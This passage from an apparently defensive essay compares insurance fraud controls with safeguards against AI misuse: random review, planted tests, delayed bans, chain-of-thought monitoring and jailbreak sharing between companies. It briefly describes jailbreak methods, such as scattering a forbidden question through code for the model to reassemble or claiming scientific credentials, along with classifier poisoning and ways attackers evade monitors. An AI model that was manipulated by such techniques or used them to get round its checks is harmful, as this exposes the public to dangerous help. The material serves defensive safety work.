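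The estimate no longer holds if someone publishes a jailbreak, because *E*(*r*) then falls to almost nothing for everybody. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company therefore keeps red-teaming after release, pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. In a simulation with example figures, risk took three months to cross the danger threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, and the company had promised to respond within one month. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

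### Random review when misses are very rare

Random audits show an insurer what its detector misses, and an AI company could likewise review randomly chosen exchanges that its classifiers allowed. The obvious objection is that harmful exchanges are too rare. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is a missed harmful one, the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000.

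At two minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, or more than five people working for a year. Measuring a change would take far more reviews, about 2.3 million exchanges in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the miss rate at the 5% significance level. The larger version of the invented insurer needed only about 1,850 audits a year to notice that its detection rate had halved, because missed fraud was about a thousand times as common as these misses.

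A company can find more harmful exchanges by sampling more heavily from those with higher classifier scores. In an invented example, the classifiers allowed 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and the company can review 10,000.

| Classifier score | Exchanges | Missed harmful ones | Reviews | Harmful ones found, on average | Each one found represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the blocking threshold | 10,000 | 60 | 5,000 | 30 | 2 |
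| Somewhat suspicious | 100,000 | 25 | 3,000 | 0.75 | 33 |
| Low | 9,890,000 | 15 | 2,000 | 0.003 | 4,945 |

Reviewers following this plan will find about 31 harmful exchanges on average, compared with 0.1 if they read 10,000 chosen completely at random. To estimate the total number of misses, the company weights each case they find by the last column, which is one divided by the chance that a reviewer would have read it. The estimate is right on average but varies widely. Most of the time reviewers will find nothing among the low scores, a result that is compatible at the 95% level with as many as 14,800 harmful exchanges there. If they find one, the estimate will rise by nearly 5,000.

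This weakness is serious because successful attackers have learned to get low scores. If the company samples more heavily near the threshold, it can measure near misses well but overlook the adaptation it wants to detect.

A slower and more capable AI model could read a large random sample and pass only suspicious exchanges to people. If it recognised 60% of the missed harmful exchanges and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, a sample of 500,000 would give a 95% chance of finding a case, and people would read only about 500 exchanges. Redwood Research similarly proposes running expensive checks on a random sample and on anything that cheaper checks find somewhat suspicious, and suggests that people read at least a few queries from every user. However, a second model may miss the same attacks as the first.

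**Planted test cases** avoid the problem that real harmful requests are rare. The company sends known harmful requests through test accounts, mixed with ordinary traffic, and counts how many its classifiers and reviewers catch. If they catch 900 of 1,000, the detection rate for that set is 90%, give or take about 2 percentage points. If the rate later falls on the same set, the cause must be in the company's own system, since users can't have altered the test. Planted cases in the human review queue would also show whether reviewers still pay attention after reading thousands of harmless exchanges.

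Planted cases can only include attacks that someone at the company knows about. If the company keeps a fixed set and also adds new attacks every month, it can tell whether a falling detection rate comes from a fault in its system or from better attacks. Of these methods, only random review could find an attack nobody had imagined, so a modest amount seems worthwhile even though it will usually find nothing.

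Tax and colleagues write that online businesses commonly approve a fixed share of transactions regardless of their score, because a business that blocks a payment can only suspect that it was fraudulent. This lets some fraud through. An AI company shouldn't do the same with requests about weapons, but it rarely needs to, because reviewers can still read a blocked request and judge whether it was harmful. They can learn the false-positive rate this way without giving anyone a dangerous answer.

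Review also intrudes on privacy. Of 300,000 randomly chosen exchanges in the first example, about 299,997 would be harmless, and some would concern illness, legal trouble or a marriage. Insurance claimants expect the insurer to check what they say, whereas many people use a chatbot like a diary. Sampling more heavily at high scores reduces the total reading but concentrates it on people such as virologists and security engineers. Redwood acknowledges that privacy concerns could block its plan, and suggests removing some personal details before review and telling users that queries to powerful models aren't private. An AI reviewer would reduce the number of conversations that people read, though some users may object to AI review too.

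### Limiting what users learn from a refusal

Unlike an insurer, an AI company can't take weeks to answer, but it can delay the penalty. If it refuses a request at once and bans the account days later, the user can't tell which of his attempts led to the ban. Card thieves face the same uncertainty after an approved payment. According to Gleave, some universal jailbreaks against the strongest models get past the immediate checks, but later monitoring would catch the account.

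Attackers can learn from refusals. Redwood suggests blocking perhaps the most suspicious 2% of biology queries while people audit the top 0.2%, but notes that blocking lets users experiment with rewording their queries. If fewer requests were blocked, attackers would learn less, but more harm would get through in the meantime.

Attackers can also practise on a stand-in model, as the bank thief did in Paladini and colleagues' simulation. This is probably the best argument against relying on secrecy. Redwood expects attackers to do something similar with open models, and would let its red teams build such copies. Gleave thinks attacks developed on copies now transfer less well because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. If he is right, hiding scores and thresholds still delays attackers somewhat.

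Explaining too little about a blocked request also hurts honest users, since they can't correct a misunderstanding. A reasonable compromise would be to tell users that a safeguard blocked their request and how to appeal, but keep the classifier's score and the exact trigger secret.

### Signals that are costly to fake

Fraudsters can't easily hide their links to a suspicious garage, but attackers can reword a request to an AI model with almost no effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking code and tell the model to reassemble it. Gleave says that many effective techniques are closer to conning a gullible person, for example by claiming to be a licensed scientist.

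Faking a laboratory job that will be verified is much harder than claiming to have one. Redwood would remove virology and similar material from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to people who had shown a passport. That model would cost perhaps five times as much, partly to pay for the monitoring. Checking people before giving them access resembles Medicare's prior approval for ambulance rides, which cut payments far more than lawsuits did.

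Such checks exclude people who have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them, such as students and independent researchers. They also fail if an attacker borrows someone else's credentials or is a qualified expert. The exclusion is easier to justify when it covers a narrow subject that few customers need. It would be very hard to justify for cybersecurity because, as Gleave points out, writing malicious software looks a lot like ordinary programming, so a company would have to verify a large share of its paying customers.

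Gleave prefers a minimum deposit to an identity check because a deposit makes new accounts expensive without revealing who the user is. A $500 deposit would put off many students but cause little trouble for a company. It would also do little to stop a well-funded criminal group, which could treat it as a business expense.

The model's own reasoning may be another signal that is hard to fake. Gleave's team can usually jailbreak a model, but finds it very difficult to keep the model from writing about the harmful goal in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If Gleave could have only one safeguard, he would monitor this text together with the answer. Probes that read a model's activations cost less to run, but he warns that they make different safeguards depend on the same internal signals, so one trick may defeat several of them. Monitoring the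 chain of thought, however, works only while models reason in text that people can read.

### Retraining on new attacks

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to keep up with new attacks, using jailbreaks it has caught, bought or found online. Gleave says that, in practice, retraining the separate classifiers is cheap but retraining the main model is slow and expensive. Tax and colleagues describe a similar stopgap in fraud detection, where investigators write a rule for a new attack and use it until the model has learned to recognise it.

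Fast retraining makes each jailbreak less valuable. Gleave compares a jailbreak to a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker may be able to exploit such a flaw quietly against a few targets, but if they use it widely, somebody will notice and fix it.

Retraining a classifier on its own labels can teach it to allow the attacks it missed, as happened at the simulated bank. An AI company therefore needs some labels from other sources, which is another reason to use random review and outside red-teamers.

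Attackers might also try to corrupt the training data. Redwood suggests a system that reads jailbreaking forums and generates training examples from what it finds, but warns that people could post misleading material there to manipulate the classifier. A person would have to approve each update.

Retraining can also make the company's tests unreliable. If the classifier learns from every attack the company's red team invents, it may get better at stopping the red team without getting better at stopping anyone else. The company that Clymer and colleagues describe avoids this by training on the red team's queries only through the same patching that real attacks would trigger.

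To measure how quickly a classifier becomes outdated, researchers can use *JailbreaksOverTime*, a dataset of harmless requests and jailbreaks from ten months of real chatbot conversations.

### Sharing attacks between companies

Insurers pool claims data partly because a fraudster refused by one company can try another. People who misuse AI can also switch easily between models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. The tests broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. They were a weak test of security because they used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and didn't adapt them after a refusal. A user whom Claude refused could therefore have tried Grok or Gemini instead, although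 the tests don't measure how many people do so.

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement members signed in March 2025 to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. According to its *Progress Update*, members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. They have also used the agreement to develop test data for requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

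Companies that receive information about attacks don't have to use it. The forum's director lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Grok's developer, xAI, isn't a member, and the forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. But Google is a member, and its Gemini was one of the two weak models in FAR.AI's test, which suggests that a lack of information about attacks wasn't the main obstacle. Gleave found that Gemini and Grok resisted misuse of biology much better than misuse of chemistry, and suspects that their developers never made areas other than biology a priority.

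AI developers also have weaker incentives to act than insurers do. An insurer that ignores a warning about a fraud ring may have to pay the ring's claims, while most of the harm from a misused AI model falls on the public. FAR.AI has therefore published a minimum standard of safeguards that competing developers already use. A regulator or large customers could demand that companies meet it, though companies could then treat the minimum as sufficient.

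AI companies don't always agree on which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave says that one developer treated a universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another said that fixing the same kind of problem wasn't in its plans. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common scale, similar to the one for software vulnerabilities. The scale's criteria (capability gained, scope and ease of use) resemble those in Anthropic's draft scale. A common scale would help companies rate jailbreaks consistently, just as IVASS's common criteria helped Italian insurers count fraud consistently.

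Outside researchers find many jailbreaks too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to copy the disclosure system that cybersecurity developed decades ago.

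Sharing can be risky, because an attacker could learn which biological research is most dangerous from a list of questions that no model should answer. Gleave would share such lists privately between developers and publish more of the material on cybersecurity, where the dangerous methods are already widely known.

None of this gives the public a measure of how often safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that confusing them may produce a system too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

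Sharing also doesn't help with open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Insurance fraudsters can't avoid insurers in the same way, because they need an insurer to pay them. As commercial safeguards improve, more misuse may move to open-weight models, and a company that looked only at its own traffic might wrongly conclude that it had deterred the misuse.

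### Penalties for people who try to evade safeguards

GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* notes that monitoring lets a developer respond to early misuse or attempted misuse by restricting the users responsible. The Medicare research suggests that the type of penalty matters, since criminal cases deterred small ambulance companies but civil suits had no detectable effect. By analogy, a well-publicised prosecution might deter many more people than a quiet account ban.

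For now, bans are probably closer to the ineffective lawsuits. Anthropic doesn't let people in China open Claude accounts, but Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone he knows there has one, because resellers supply them. Prosecution requires knowing who the user is, and many services don't check their users' identities.

Some people who want to commit mass murder won't fear prison, but they may still fear early discovery, because an investigation would stop their plan. For them, a penalty works mainly by interrupting the attempt, so it has to come before they get the help they need.

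Penalties can also hurt many innocent people, because the more requests anyone sends, the more likely they are to be flagged at least once. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of real requests in Cunningham and colleagues' test. If each harmless request independently had that chance of being flagged, a researcher who sent 1,000 a year would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. A company that banned people at the first flag would soon lose many of its heaviest users, especially those working in biology or security.

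One reader of Redwood's proposal, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, objected on the Alignment Forum that a paying customer banned by mistake will choose a competitor with weaker safeguards, so companies have an incentive to ignore risks. Insurers face some of this pressure because honest customers can leave, but they save money when they catch fraud, while an AI company may gain nothing financially from stopping a harmful request.

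Companies can reduce wrongful bans by making penalties gradual. In Clymer and colleagues' design, repeated suspicious requests lead first to a temporary suspension, then a warning and finally a ban, and a person reviews the case before the company reports anyone to the police. If a person also checked every flag before a ban and wrongly confirmed 1 in 100, the researcher's yearly risk of a wrongful ban would fall from 39% to about 0.5%. About 50 out of 10,000 such researchers would still be wrongly banned each year, so the company would need a quick appeals process. The commercial problem would remain unless competitors adopted similar rules.
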